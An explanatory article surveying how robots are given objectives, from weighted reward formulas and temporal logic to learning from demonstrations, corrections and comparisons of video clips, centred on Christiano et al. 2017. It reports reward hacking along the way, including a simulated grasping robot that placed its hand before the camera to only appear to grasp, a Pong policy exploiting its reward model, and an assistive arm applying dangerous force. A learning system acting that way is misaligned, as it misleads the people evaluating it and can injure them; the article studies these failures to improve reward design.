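# Teaching robots what to do through human preferences, play and interaction instead of formal specifications

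## What it means to give a robot an objective

In robot learning, a machine acquires its behaviour from data or practice, not from a programmer's step-by-step instructions. Every method needs an objective, which defines what counts as doing the job well. Engineers can write the objective as a formula that scores behaviour or as a set of logical rules. They can also let the robot infer it from people, who compare recordings of its behaviour, show it what to do, praise it, push its arm or take over its controls. Learning from people attracts interest largely because objectives are so hard to write down that specialists fail even on small tasks.

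### One task, written two ways

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) builds its analysis around a household task in which a robot arm carries a mug of coffee from the top of a cabinet down to a table while a person sits nearby. If the mug is full, the arm has to avoid both a spill and a collision, and the person may also have preferences about the route that nobody has asked about.

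At each moment, the arm's sensors produce an observation, and a *policy* maps it to an action, which is a set of motor commands. The policy is usually a neural network. As the arm moves from the cabinet to the table, the recorded sequence of observations and actions forms a *trajectory*. A *segment* is a short piece of a trajectory.

A *reward function* assigns a number to each situation and action, and a trajectory's *return* is the sum of those numbers. *Reinforcement learning* methods improve a policy by trial and error. The robot acts, and an algorithm adds up the reward and adjusts the policy to make high-return behaviour more likely. According to *RoboReward* (2026), the standard choice in many robot applications is now a single score for the whole attempt rather than one for each step.

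Losey and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable aspects of the task scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With invented features and weights, the mug task might become:

r = 5 · upright + 1 · low + 3 · clear + 10 · arrived

"Upright" is 1 when the mug is level and 0 when it is on its side, "low" is 1 just above the table surface, "clear" is 1 when the arm keeps half a metre from the person, and "arrived" is 1 once the mug stands on the table. Although each weight looks sensible by itself, the robot collects points at every step up to a fixed time limit, so reaching the table one step sooner gains up to 10 points, while holding the mug half-tipped for three steps loses 7.5. If a sloppy grip saves a single step, the best policy under this formula may well spill the coffee.

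Better weights would fix that, but they would not help with a laptop on the table. The formula has no term for the laptop, so a route that passes the mug over the keyboard scores as well as one that goes around it. Bajcsy's lecture slides, *Sources of human feedback*, describe a user study in which one of the tasks is to keep the cup away from a laptop. Some omissions are harder to repair. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a program can compute the distance between objects from their measured positions, whereas a condition such as cleanliness needs other evidence, and that a reward does not protect anything the robot does not measure.

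The alternative is a *formal specification* in *temporal logic*, a language for exact statements about time. (The term "formal specification" covers reward formulas too, since they also have an exact meaning.) Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, introduce two operators that do most of the work: G, "always", and F, "eventually". In signal temporal logic, the variant for continuous measurements, each basic statement compares a measured quantity with a threshold, and the operators can carry time limits. The mug task becomes:

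G (tilt ≤ 10°) ∧ G (distance to person ≥ 30 cm) ∧ F[0, 20 s] (mug on table)

The sign ∧ means "and". The logic gives both a yes or no and a number called *robustness*, the margin by which the motion meets or misses a condition. For an "always" condition, robustness is the smallest margin at any moment. If the arm's closest approach to the person is 33 cm and the limit is 30 cm, the robustness of the distance condition is 3 cm. If the arm dips to 28 cm for an instant, the robustness is −2 cm, no matter how careful the rest of the motion is. This is the main difference from the weighted sum, where good behavior at one moment can make up for bad behavior at another.

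The rule does not rank the trajectories that satisfy it. An arm that carries the mug at head height satisfies the rule, although Losey and colleagues give carrying the coffee too far above the table as an example of what a person might dislike. An engineer could add a height limit, but would then need a number that the person has probably never thought about. An exact rule can also contain mistakes. Tumova and colleagues give a formula that is meant, among other things, to keep a mobile robot off an epoxy floor. As printed, that part reads "not always on epoxy" instead of "always not on epoxy", so a robot that drives across the floor and off again satisfies it. Researchers have tested how well people can check such rules.

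### How people write reward formulas in practice

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) is the fullest study of reward functions in use. It reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and examined ten of them closely, mostly by corresponding with their authors. The eight research groups that described how they designed their reward function had all written a weighted sum of features, trained a policy on it, looked at the result, and then changed the weights or the features until the driving seemed satisfactory.

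Knox and colleagues tested reward functions by comparing a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Anyone would prefer the parked car. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the car that crashed a higher return, presumably because points for progress outweighed the penalty for the collision. They then calculated how many kilometres per collision a policy would have to manage before each function scored driving above staying parked. All nine thresholds were lower than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest function, a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as that driver would have scored above staying parked.

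One argument for lenient penalties is that a learner that loses heavily for every collision may find it safest not to move, and never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues accept that this happens, but they propose keeping the true objective fixed and using leniency only as a temporary aid, with a collision weight that starts small and rises to its proper value as the policy improves. That seems right, but it requires the designer to know which parts of the formula state the goal and which are hints for the learner. Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly mixed in such hints, for example penalties for changing lanes, which would also discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. None of the eight closely examined papers in that group explicitly separated the hints from the goal.

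The sample is small and confined to driving, and one of the nine functions came from a racing game. But *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) found the same habit elsewhere: 92% of 24 expert practitioners had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The study also observed 30 experts designing rewards for a tiny grid world, in which a simulated creature should spend as much time as possible fed but can eat only when it is not thirsty. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. Even so, 53% of the experts wrote rewards under which the best possible behaviour differed significantly from what they intended, and 68% fitted the reward so closely to their chosen learning algorithm or its settings that it worked less well with others. The experts tended to make the same mistake as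 in the half-tipped mug example, judging each situation on its own merits although the algorithm adds up rewards over time. Points for a quenched thirst seem helpful, for instance, but if they are large enough, the best policy is to stand by the water and drink.

Language models have since taken over much of this work. In the systems that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares, a model writes a reward function as code, the system trains a policy on it, and the model revises the code based on the result. These rewards typically far outperform human-written ones on benchmarks. Most are still weighted sums, though, and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients. Human designers followed the same procedure, but their patience no longer limits it.

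### Inferring the objective from people

A person can usually carry a mug even if they cannot write a good formula for doing it. A *demonstration* is a recording of a person making the robot do a task, for instance by guiding its arm by hand from cabinet to table. *Imitation learning* means learning from demonstrations. Its most direct form, behaviour cloning, trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrated actions. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, then optimises the robot's behaviour for that reward. Its appeal is that what the robot learns can generalise. If the robot has learned that the mug should stay low and level, it can apply this to a table of a different height, where copied joint movements might be useless.

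The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that inferring a reward function from demonstrations is difficult because several reward functions can make the same policy optimal. A person who guides the mug around the laptop may want to protect the laptop, or may just find that route easier on the wrist. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every demonstration optimal.

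Demonstrations narrow down the possible rewards but don't identify a single one, and Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argued in *Inverse Reward Design* for treating hand-written formulas the same way. A designer writes a reward with certain training situations in mind and checks that it works there. In a new situation, the formula is only evidence of what the designer wanted. If no laptop was present when the engineer tuned the mug formula, the missing laptop term is only weak evidence that laptops don't matter, and a robot that treats the formula this way has reason to be cautious around one.

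### A model of noisy choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a common way to read all such evidence. They treat anything a person does to teach the robot as a choice from a set of options, each of which corresponds to some robot behaviour. The person tends to choose options with high reward, but not reliably. For an option c from a set C, the probability of the choice is proportional to exp(β × reward):

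P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), with the sum over all options c′ in C

The number β measures how closely the person's choices follow the reward. If the rewards of two options differ by 1, the person picks between them at random when β = 0. The person picks the better option about 73% of the time at β = 1 and about 95% of the time at β = 3, and this share approaches 100% as β grows without limit.

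The robot uses the formula in reverse, applying Bayes' rule to raise the probability of reward functions that made the observed choice more likely. Suppose it starts with two equally probable hypotheses about the mug. If the laptop matters, going around it is better than going over it by 2 points. If the laptop doesn't matter, going around is worse by 1 point because the route is longer. With β = 1, a person takes the detour with probability 0.88 under the first hypothesis and 0.27 under the second. Seeing one detour raises the robot's confidence that the laptop matters from 50% to 77%, and seeing a second raises it to 91%.

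In a *comparison*, the options are the two trajectories shown. The same two-option formula is used to learn from short video clips. In a *physical correction*, where a person pushes or pulls the robot's body, the options are all the displacements the person could have applied at that moment, including none. To turn a push into a trajectory that a reward function can score, the robot bends its planned path smoothly through the displaced point while keeping the start and end fixed. If someone presses the arm down towards the table, the robot treats this as evidence that the lower path is better than the paths other pushes would have produced, so "low" probably deserves a larger weight.

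Switching the robot off is also a choice between two options. The person can let the robot complete its planned trajectory or press the button, which produces a trajectory that follows the plan up to that moment and then stays put. The robot can conclude that standing still with the mug in mid-air is probably better than continuing, and lower its estimate of the reward for similar plans. A demonstration is also a choice, but among all possible trajectories.

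The difficulty is that the robot can't always see the options a person chose from. In a comparison it knows exactly what the person rejected, but with a correction it has to guess, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a worse inference. A person who presses the arm down may also tilt the mug without meaning to, since a push on a jointed arm rarely changes only one thing. A robot that takes the push literally would infer that the person likes tilted mugs. Jeon and colleagues concede that with a wrong model of the person, a robot could end up with a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand. The noisy-choice model therefore still requires specification, but part of the job shifts from describing the task to describing the teacher, which may or may not be easier.

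### What teaching costs, and what can go wrong

*Sample efficiency* means how little a method needs in order to learn a behaviour. For robots, that includes human effort, meaning the hours people spend demonstrating, comparing, correcting or tuning weights. Jeon and colleagues note that some kinds of feedback take longer than others, and that a robot could weigh this time against the expected information gain when choosing what to ask for. In their test environments, demonstrations were the best feedback to request early on, when the robot had little information about the reward, and comparisons became better later for fine-tuning.

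The other resource a method uses is robot experience, the amount of acting the robot itself must do. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives the example of a search with five rounds, ten candidate rewards per round and a million steps of practice for each candidate, or 50 million steps in total. That is feasible in simulation, but a physical arm taking ten steps a second would need about 58 days without a pause. A method can use very little of one resource and a prohibitive amount of the other, so a claim that it is "efficient" isn't very informative unless the reader knows which resource it refers to.

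A robot can cause harm while it is learning or through the behaviour it ends up with. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes a policy for a simulated assistive arm that scratches a patient's itch. The policy scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point the robot pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The training was harmless because it took place in simulation, but the finished policy would be dangerous in a home.

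*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) stresses that safety is also critical during learning, when a walking robot can fall or a robot hand can drop what it holds. The survey *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) covers methods that improve performance safely and methods that formally certify a learned policy. It gives work close to people as a case where safety is imperative.

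Training a robot in an enclosure, away from anything it could break, is an easy way to prevent harm during learning. But *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (2017) points out that the enclosure would probably contain no people, so it does not represent the place where the robot will work. An arm that has practised alone with the mug has had no chance to learn what to do when someone reaches across the table. The paper proposes bringing the robot into its new environment with weak motors and allowing higher torque only after it has proved sufficiently safe there. This assumes that a safety violation at low torque does less damage, which is reasonable if the arm hits someone but less so if it spills hot coffee on them.

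## Comparing short video clips: Christiano et al. 2017

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) trained simulated robots and video-game players without giving them a reward formula. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better. From these comparisons the program learned a *reward model*, a reward function fitted to human judgements, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm used it to train the policy.

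A comparison only requires a person to recognise good behaviour. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a sports coach, whose comments help a professional athlete even though the coach could not perform at that level. This matters most for robots with bodies unlike ours. Most people can guide a robot arm holding a mug by hand, but few could show a four-legged robot how to move all its joints at once.

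The method is now better known outside robotics. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) notes that researchers often cite the 2017 paper as a seminal reference for RLHF, which later played a decisive role in aligning large language models with human objectives.

### Earlier work with ranked behaviour

*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) had already tested the basic idea on a robot in a maze and on two interacting robots. Its motivation was swarm robotics, where an engineer knows what the swarm should do as a group but not what reward to give each robot.

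Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, then tried to reduce the number of questions. Their program shows an expert one whole trajectory at a time, and the expert says whether it beats the best one so far. The program sorts the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters, describes each trajectory by the share of time spent in each cluster, and scores it with a weighted sum of those shares. They tested it on two simulated problems, driving an underpowered car out of a valley and choosing drug doses for a cancer patient. After about 15 rankings, it caught up with inverse reinforcement learning, which had received a full expert demonstration. The expert doing the ranking in these tests was a *synthetic teacher*, a program that compares trajectories using a known measure of success, rather than a person.

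Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* replaced whole trajectories with short snippets, which are easier to judge. Both snippets in a pair started from the same state, so the simulator had to be able to put the robot in any state the program selected. The expert was automated too. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues' *Programming by Feedback* (2014) added a model of the user's mistakes and applied the approach to a physical robot, the small humanoid Nao.

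These systems scored behaviour with simple formulas based on a limited set of features. Christiano and colleagues used neural networks for both the policy and the reward, and applied them to simulated bodies with dozens of degrees of freedom and to games seen only as screen images. They could not reset the simulator at will, so the two clips in a pair generally began from different situations. By their estimate, they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had, but this took less than ten times as much human time because the clips were short.

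### Three processes running at once

The program maintains two networks, the policy and the reward model, and three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts in the simulator. The reward model assigns a reward to every step, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total.
2. The program cuts pairs of segments from the policy's latest trajectories and shows them to a person as clips. The person answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell".
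3. A supervised learning algorithm, which fits a network to examples with known answers, refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

The processes run in parallel, so the policy keeps training while the person compares a pair of clips, and its target shifts whenever new answers change the reward model. A policy that has settled into one way of moving may then never try the behaviour that now scores better. For the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues therefore adjusted a bonus for varied actions to keep the policy exploring.

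The reward model is there to save human time. Reinforcement learning at this scale needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and nobody could score all of it. In an Atari run, each of 5,500 comparisons showed two clips of 25 steps. That makes 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the 50 million steps the policy practised. The reward model scored the rest. (Christiano and colleagues put the share at "about 0.1%" in the abstract of the conference version, which seems low for these runs.)

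People make most of the comparisons early in training. In the robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons use clips from an untrained policy that moves at random. The rate of comparisons then falls to half its initial value after 2 million steps and to a quarter after 6 million. Comparisons continue throughout training because a better policy gets into situations that no earlier clip has shown.

### From choices to rewards

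If R₁ and R₂ are the rewards that the reward model assigns to two clips, summed over their steps, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is:

P(1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the noisy-choice formula from the previous section with two options and β = 1. There is no need to estimate β separately, because the network can learn larger or smaller rewards. Statisticians call the formula the Bradley–Terry model. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, in that the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

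Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. The formula gives a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73 that a person prefers the first clip. It also implies that a person almost never picks the worse clip when the difference is large, but people sometimes press the wrong key or look away even when the better clip is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the probability to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.71.

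To fit the reward model, the algorithm minimises the *cross-entropy loss*, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the answer the person actually chose:

loss = − Σ [ μ₁ · log P(1 preferred) + μ₂ · log P(2 preferred) ]

The sum runs over the stored comparisons. If the person chose the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. For a tie both are ½, which pulls the two clips' total predicted rewards towards each other. The program discards "can't tell" answers.

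In the example, the loss is −log 0.71 = 0.35 if the person chose the first clip and −log 0.29 = 1.23 if they chose the second. In the second case, the algorithm adjusts the network to assign more reward to the steps of the second clip and less to those of the first. The 10% assumption also limits the damage from a careless answer. Since no predicted probability can fall below 5%, one answer can add at most 3.0 to the loss. Without the assumption, an answer that contradicted a predicted difference of 10 would add about 10, and training might distort a good reward function to fit that answer.

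The person never says which moment of a clip was good, so the algorithm can work this out only from many comparisons. If clips with an upright robot usually win, whatever else happens in them, the loss is lowest when the reward model assigns higher reward to the steps where the robot is upright.

### Keeping the task out of the simulator

Comparisons leave part of the reward undetermined. If the network adds 1 to the reward of every step, the total rewards of two equally long clips rise by the same amount, so the predictions of which clip a person will prefer stay the same. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalised the predicted rewards to have an average of zero and a fixed spread.

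That arbitrary constant would matter if attempts could end early. A robot that gets a small positive reward for every step collects more by staying upright longer, whatever else it does, while one that gets a small negative reward does best by falling immediately. The usual versions of several of these tasks do end when the robot falls. Christiano and colleagues saw a related problem, which is that ending an attempt at a fall gives the learner information about the task that didn't come from a person. They removed these endings from the robot tasks and instead added a penalty to the true reward, which the learner could discover only through comparisons. In the Atari games, they hid the loss of a life from the learner and covered the score on the screen with a black box.

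Christiano et al. also removed the usual penalty for large motor torques, because a viewer cannot see torque in a video. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but on a physical robot it would leave out something important, since force injures people and wears out joints. The simulated arm from the previous section that pressed far too hard on a patient might look gentle enough in a two-second clip.

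### Choosing which clips to show

The program trains an *ensemble* of three reward models. Each learns from its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appear several times and others not at all. The program normalises each model's output separately and uses the average as the reward. For each model, it holds back about 37% of the comparisons to check whether the model has merely memorised the answers.

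The program also uses the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show the person. It generates about ten times as many candidate pairs as it will show, has each model predict the person's answer, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. Suppose the three models give the first clip of one pair a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 probability of being preferred, and the first clip of another pair 0.5 each time. Both average 0.5, but only the first pair is worth asking about. In the second, all three models rate the clips about equally good, and a person might well call it a tie.

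The evidence for choosing questions by disagreement is mixed. In some tasks, it gave worse results than choosing them at random, and Christiano and colleagues call their rule a crude approximation. The three models can disagree about a pair whose answer makes no difference to what the policy should do. A better rule would estimate how much each answer is likely to improve the policy, but this is harder to compute. Wilson and colleagues had already found that the benefit of selecting questions depends on the task. For the car in the valley, the program needed more than 500 random questions to match the results of 50 chosen for their expected effect on its beliefs. In two other tasks, swinging up a jointed pendulum and balancing a bicycle, well-chosen questions helped only slightly.

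### Results with people and with a synthetic teacher

The eight robot tasks, all in the physics simulator MuJoCo, included running with one, two or four legs, swimming, reaching for a target and balancing pendulums. Each had a known reward formula, hidden from the learner. Christiano and colleagues used these formulas to measure success and compare three conditions: learning from people, learning from a synthetic teacher that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

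Most of the people comparing clips were contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm. They took three to five seconds per answer on average, so a task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Their instructions told them to "select the one in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in the clip. For example, they were told to ignore a difference in the number of lives left if it came from something that happened before the clip.

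The contractors also received one or two sentences on what counted as better. For the one-legged Hopper, the centre of the robot should move to the right, and height broke ties. For the reaching arm, staying at a medium distance from the target was better than being near for a while and then far away. These instructions are also specifications, written in plain English and in order of priority. They are much easier to write than a weighted formula, but the experiments on standard tasks don't show that people can convey a goal without anyone first putting it into words.

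With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight robot tasks, although training was less stable. With 1,400 answers from the synthetic teacher, it did slightly better than training on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the learned reward guides training better because it also rewards behaviour that usually comes just before success. In the conference version, they add that the scale of the rewards or the exploration bonus may explain the difference.

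People were usually slightly less effective teachers than the program, which followed the true reward. Depending on the robot task, a human answer was anywhere from half as useful as a synthetic one to equally useful. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, which learned significantly better from people. They had been told to prefer a robot that stood upright and to consider its speed only after that. The true reward also contained a bonus for staying upright, but a less useful one. The two teachers therefore had slightly different objectives, and some of the credit for Ant's better result belongs to the instructions.

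The seven Atari games were harder. With 3,300 synthetic answers, the method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning in Pong and in the shooting game BeamRider. It approached that level more slowly in Seaquest and Qbert, and never reached it in Space Invaders and Breakout, though it improved substantially. In most games, 5,500 human answers worked about as well as the same number of synthetic answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human answers were less effective because people make mistakes, different contractors judged the same run by different standards, and contractors worked at irregular hours, so their answers bunched around a few stages of training.

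In Qbert, where a character hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks, the policy taught by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Leike, Martic and Legg, who co-wrote the paper, say more bluntly in *Learning through human feedback* (2017) that the method failed completely in "a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout".

But in Enduro, a racing game, the policy trained on people's preferences beat the standard algorithm that learned from the score. Leike and colleagues describe the policy's results as superhuman. A policy that steers at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so ordinary trial and error provides little to learn from, as do comparisons by a synthetic teacher that looks only at the score. People tended to prefer any progress towards overtaking.

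In both Ant and Enduro, people did well because they rewarded steps on the way to the goal. Reward designers also like to add such hints to their formulas. The same caution applies here, because a reward model can't distinguish a clip preferred for showing the goal from one preferred for showing progress towards it.

The evidence for all these comparisons between people and the program is thin. Each curve for human feedback comes from a single run, whereas the other curves average five runs for the robot tasks and three for the games. For two robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, one of the researchers gave the answers because time was short. In Hopper, one contractor departed from the usual schedule, and progress was visibly irregular. People can replace the formula in many tasks, but it is much less certain whether they teach any one task better or worse than the program does.

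### Backflips and other behaviours without a formula

The method is meant for tasks that, unlike the standard ones, have no formula for measuring success. In the best-known example, the one-legged Hopper learned to flip backwards, land upright and do it again from 900 comparisons, given in less than an hour. A two-legged runner learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, also in under an hour. In Enduro, about 1,300 comparisons taught an agent to stay level with other cars instead of passing them for much of the time, although changes in the background confused it.

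OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compares the backflip with one trained on a hand-written reward that took two hours to create. The formula multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grows with height, backward movement and how hard the motors drive the joints in the direction they are already turning. It produces backflips, but less elegant ones, according to OpenAI.

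This is the closest the study comes to directly comparing the two ways of stating an objective, and human feedback took half the time. But the comparison included only one attempt with each approach, and the people who built the method judged the results. Researchers also gave the feedback for all three new behaviours, so these results provide little evidence of how well a stranger could teach a backflip.

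### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues ran *ablations*, experiments that each remove or replace one component of the method, to find out which components matter. They used a synthetic teacher throughout, with 700 answers for each robot task and 5,500 for most games.

The most instructive change was to ask all the questions at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but didn't try to win any, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. Early clips show a beginner's play, and a reward model fitted to them covers only part of what matters later. Leike and colleagues also describe this failure. Once feedback stops, the policy continues to reach new situations, and the reward model has to estimate their value. If it overestimates the value of any of them, the policy will learn to reach those situations and stay in them.

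The teacher in this experiment answered every question correctly, so human error didn't cause the endless rally. The problem was that the answers came too early. Continuing to ask questions helps because a policy that starts to exploit an error in the reward model also produces clips of that behavior, which a teacher can then rate lower. A separate section covers later studies of cases where this isn't enough.

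Another ablation, run only on the robot tasks, replaced the clips with single frames. Performance dropped so much that making up for it would have taken significantly more comparisons. The reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame. People need a moment to understand even the shortest clip, and beyond a certain length, the time they take grows in proportion to the length of the clip. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose the shortest clips in that proportional range, which lasted one to two seconds.

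Christiano and colleagues also tested whether comparisons work better than scores. To test scores, they had the teacher give the exact total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that number. Comparisons worked much better in the robot tasks, although in principle a score contains more information because it also shows how much better one clip is than another. This is probably because rewards vary so widely in size that the network struggles to fit them. In the games, where the program reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither form was consistently better. Human scores would presumably do worse than these exact ones. In the researchers' experience, people found it much easier to be consistent in comparisons than in scores, but the researchers didn't measure this.

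### From the simulator to a physical robot

Every experiment in the study took place in a simulator or a video game. Learning the backflip took less than an hour of a person's time but about 70 hours of simulated practice, which OpenAI could run much faster than real time. A physical robot would have to practice for almost three days without a break, and it would fall repeatedly at first. Training on the games took 50 million steps, or about 930 hours at 15 steps per second.

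Christiano and colleagues calculated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in human labour at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were similar, they argued, there was little to gain from asking people for fewer comparisons. This assumes that practice costs little, but a physical robot needs someone to supervise it and put it back on its feet. Leike and colleagues concluded from the same experiments that the method needed too many comparisons, several hundred to several thousand per task, to be useful in the real world. Later work reduced both the number of comparisons and the amount of practice.

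The method also depends on what a person can see. OpenAI describes a robot that was meant to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. After someone noticed the problem, the researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, which solved it for that task.

Leike and colleagues regard the person's ability to spot and correct undesired behaviour as a crucial part of any safety system. Comparisons provide this for the finished policy, as the Pong example shows, but do much less for safety during training. The person sees only a small sample of the policy's behaviour, always afterwards, and cannot stop it. This is harmless in a simulator. But if a physical arm learned to carry coffee this way, it would have to spill some or hit the person at the table before the reward model could learn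 from clips that doing so is bad.

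## Learning from fewer comparisons: chosen questions and reused experience

The 2017 method needed hundreds or thousands of comparisons per task, partly because its reward model was a neural network that started with no information about which aspects of a clip mattered. A choice between two clips provides at most one *bit*, the information in a coin toss. Researchers have since reduced the number of comparisons in two ways. The first is to keep the reward as simple as the weighted sum in the mug task, so that only a few numbers are unknown, and to choose each question carefully. The second is to keep the neural network but learn more from the experience the robot collects between questions.

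### How an answer narrows down the weights

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues took the first route in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017). They argue that people find it hard to demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre, or even to score one. In their approach, an engineer supplies the features and the program learns only the weights.

Suppose the robot in the mug task has to learn two weights, one for keeping the mug low and one for staying clear of the person. It shows the person two paths. Path A scores 0.9 on "low" and 0.4 on "clear", and path B scores 0.5 and 0.8. Path B gives up 0.4 on "low" to gain 0.4 on "clear", so a person who picks it puts more weight on "clear". The next pair might offer a gain of only 0.2 on "clear" for the same loss of 0.4 on "low". If the person still picks the clearer path, the weight on "clear" is more than twice the weight on "low".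 Otherwise the ratio is between one and two. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights, and ten perfect answers could distinguish up to 1,024 regions of them.

People make mistakes, so the program doesn't rule out any set of weights completely. It updates the probability of each set with Bayes' rule and the noisy-choice formula, as in the detour example. Sadigh and colleagues then have the program search for the question that should remove the most *volume*, meaning the most probability before it rescales the rest to add up to 1. In a driving simulation, this method found the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't construct new trajectories for them.

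### When the best-scoring question is useless

Let p be the probability that the person picks the first trajectory, averaged over all the weights still in play. The expected volume removed is then

1 − p² − (1 − p)²

This is largest when p = ½, so the program looks for questions whose answers it can't predict. Showing the same trajectory twice produces such a question. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proved that no question scores higher, although the answer reveals nothing about the weights.

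Volume removal had still worked well in earlier studies. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the many local peaks in the search, where the algorithm tends to get stuck. The question it finds there may well be more informative than the one that scores highest on volume removal.

Milder versions of the problem remain. A robot choosing a speed between 0 and 10 metres per second to reach for a plate might ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. The answer would rule out half the possible speeds, but nobody can see the difference between the two.

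Bıyık and colleagues therefore choose questions by *information gain*, which subtracts the person's uncertainty about the answer from the robot's:

information gain = H(p) − average of H(p_w)

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

H is the *entropy*, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The probability p is the same average as before, and p_w is the probability for a person whose weights are w.

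Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the laptop on the table matters to the person and that it doesn't. If the person would pick the first path with probability 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.1 under the other, the average is 0.5, so the robot's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. The person's uncertainty is 0.47 bits under either hypothesis, so the expected information gain is the difference, 0.53 bits. If the two paths are identical, the person's uncertainty is also 1 bit and the gain is zero.

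| Question | Chance of picking the first path if the laptop matters | Chance if it doesn't | Expected volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths that separate the hypotheses | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.53 bits |
| The same path twice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One path clearly better either way | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0 |
| The detour around the laptop from the first section | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.30 bits |

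Planning the best sequence of questions in advance is computationally intractable, so the program picks only the best next question. In 2019 Bıyık and colleagues offered a proof that this shortcut comes close to the best possible sequence. But Bıyık, Losey and colleagues say in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (2021) that choosing questions by information gain has no such guarantee, because the property it would need doesn't hold when each question depends on earlier answers.

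Both papers also prove a rule for when to stop asking questions. The designer sets how many bits of information each question must be expected to provide, and the robot stops when no question meets its threshold. This is sensible, but someone has to decide how much information justifies taking a minute of a person's time.

The 2019 study compared choosing questions by information gain and by volume removal in four simulated environments, with 100 randomly drawn reward functions. In all four, the learned weights approached the true weights faster with information gain. Synthetic teachers also answered fewer information-gain questions wrongly than volume-removal questions, though random questions were almost as easy for them as the information-gain ones.

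Fifteen people took part in tests on simulated driving and throwing tasks, and 12 in tests on a physical Fetch, a mobile robot with a seven-jointed arm. Each participant answered 30 questions per task, half from each method, in random order. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the driving and throwing tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions. Bıyık and colleagues didn't test this preference on the Fetch because computing the best motion for its arm would have taken too long, so the study doesn't show whether the information-gain questions led the physical robot to learn better behaviour.

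### Starting from a demonstration

Even a well-chosen comparison provides at most one bit of information, whereas a demonstration shows a whole trajectory that the person considers good. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) therefore combines the two in a method called DemPref, which uses a demonstration to form a first estimate of the weights and then refines it through comparisons.

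Bıyık and colleagues (2021) argue for collecting demonstrations before asking questions, because a demonstration carries the same information whenever it comes, but the program can choose better questions if it has already seen one. This agrees with what Jeon and colleagues found in their test environments. In Bıyık and colleagues' simulated tests, the order made a small but consistent difference.

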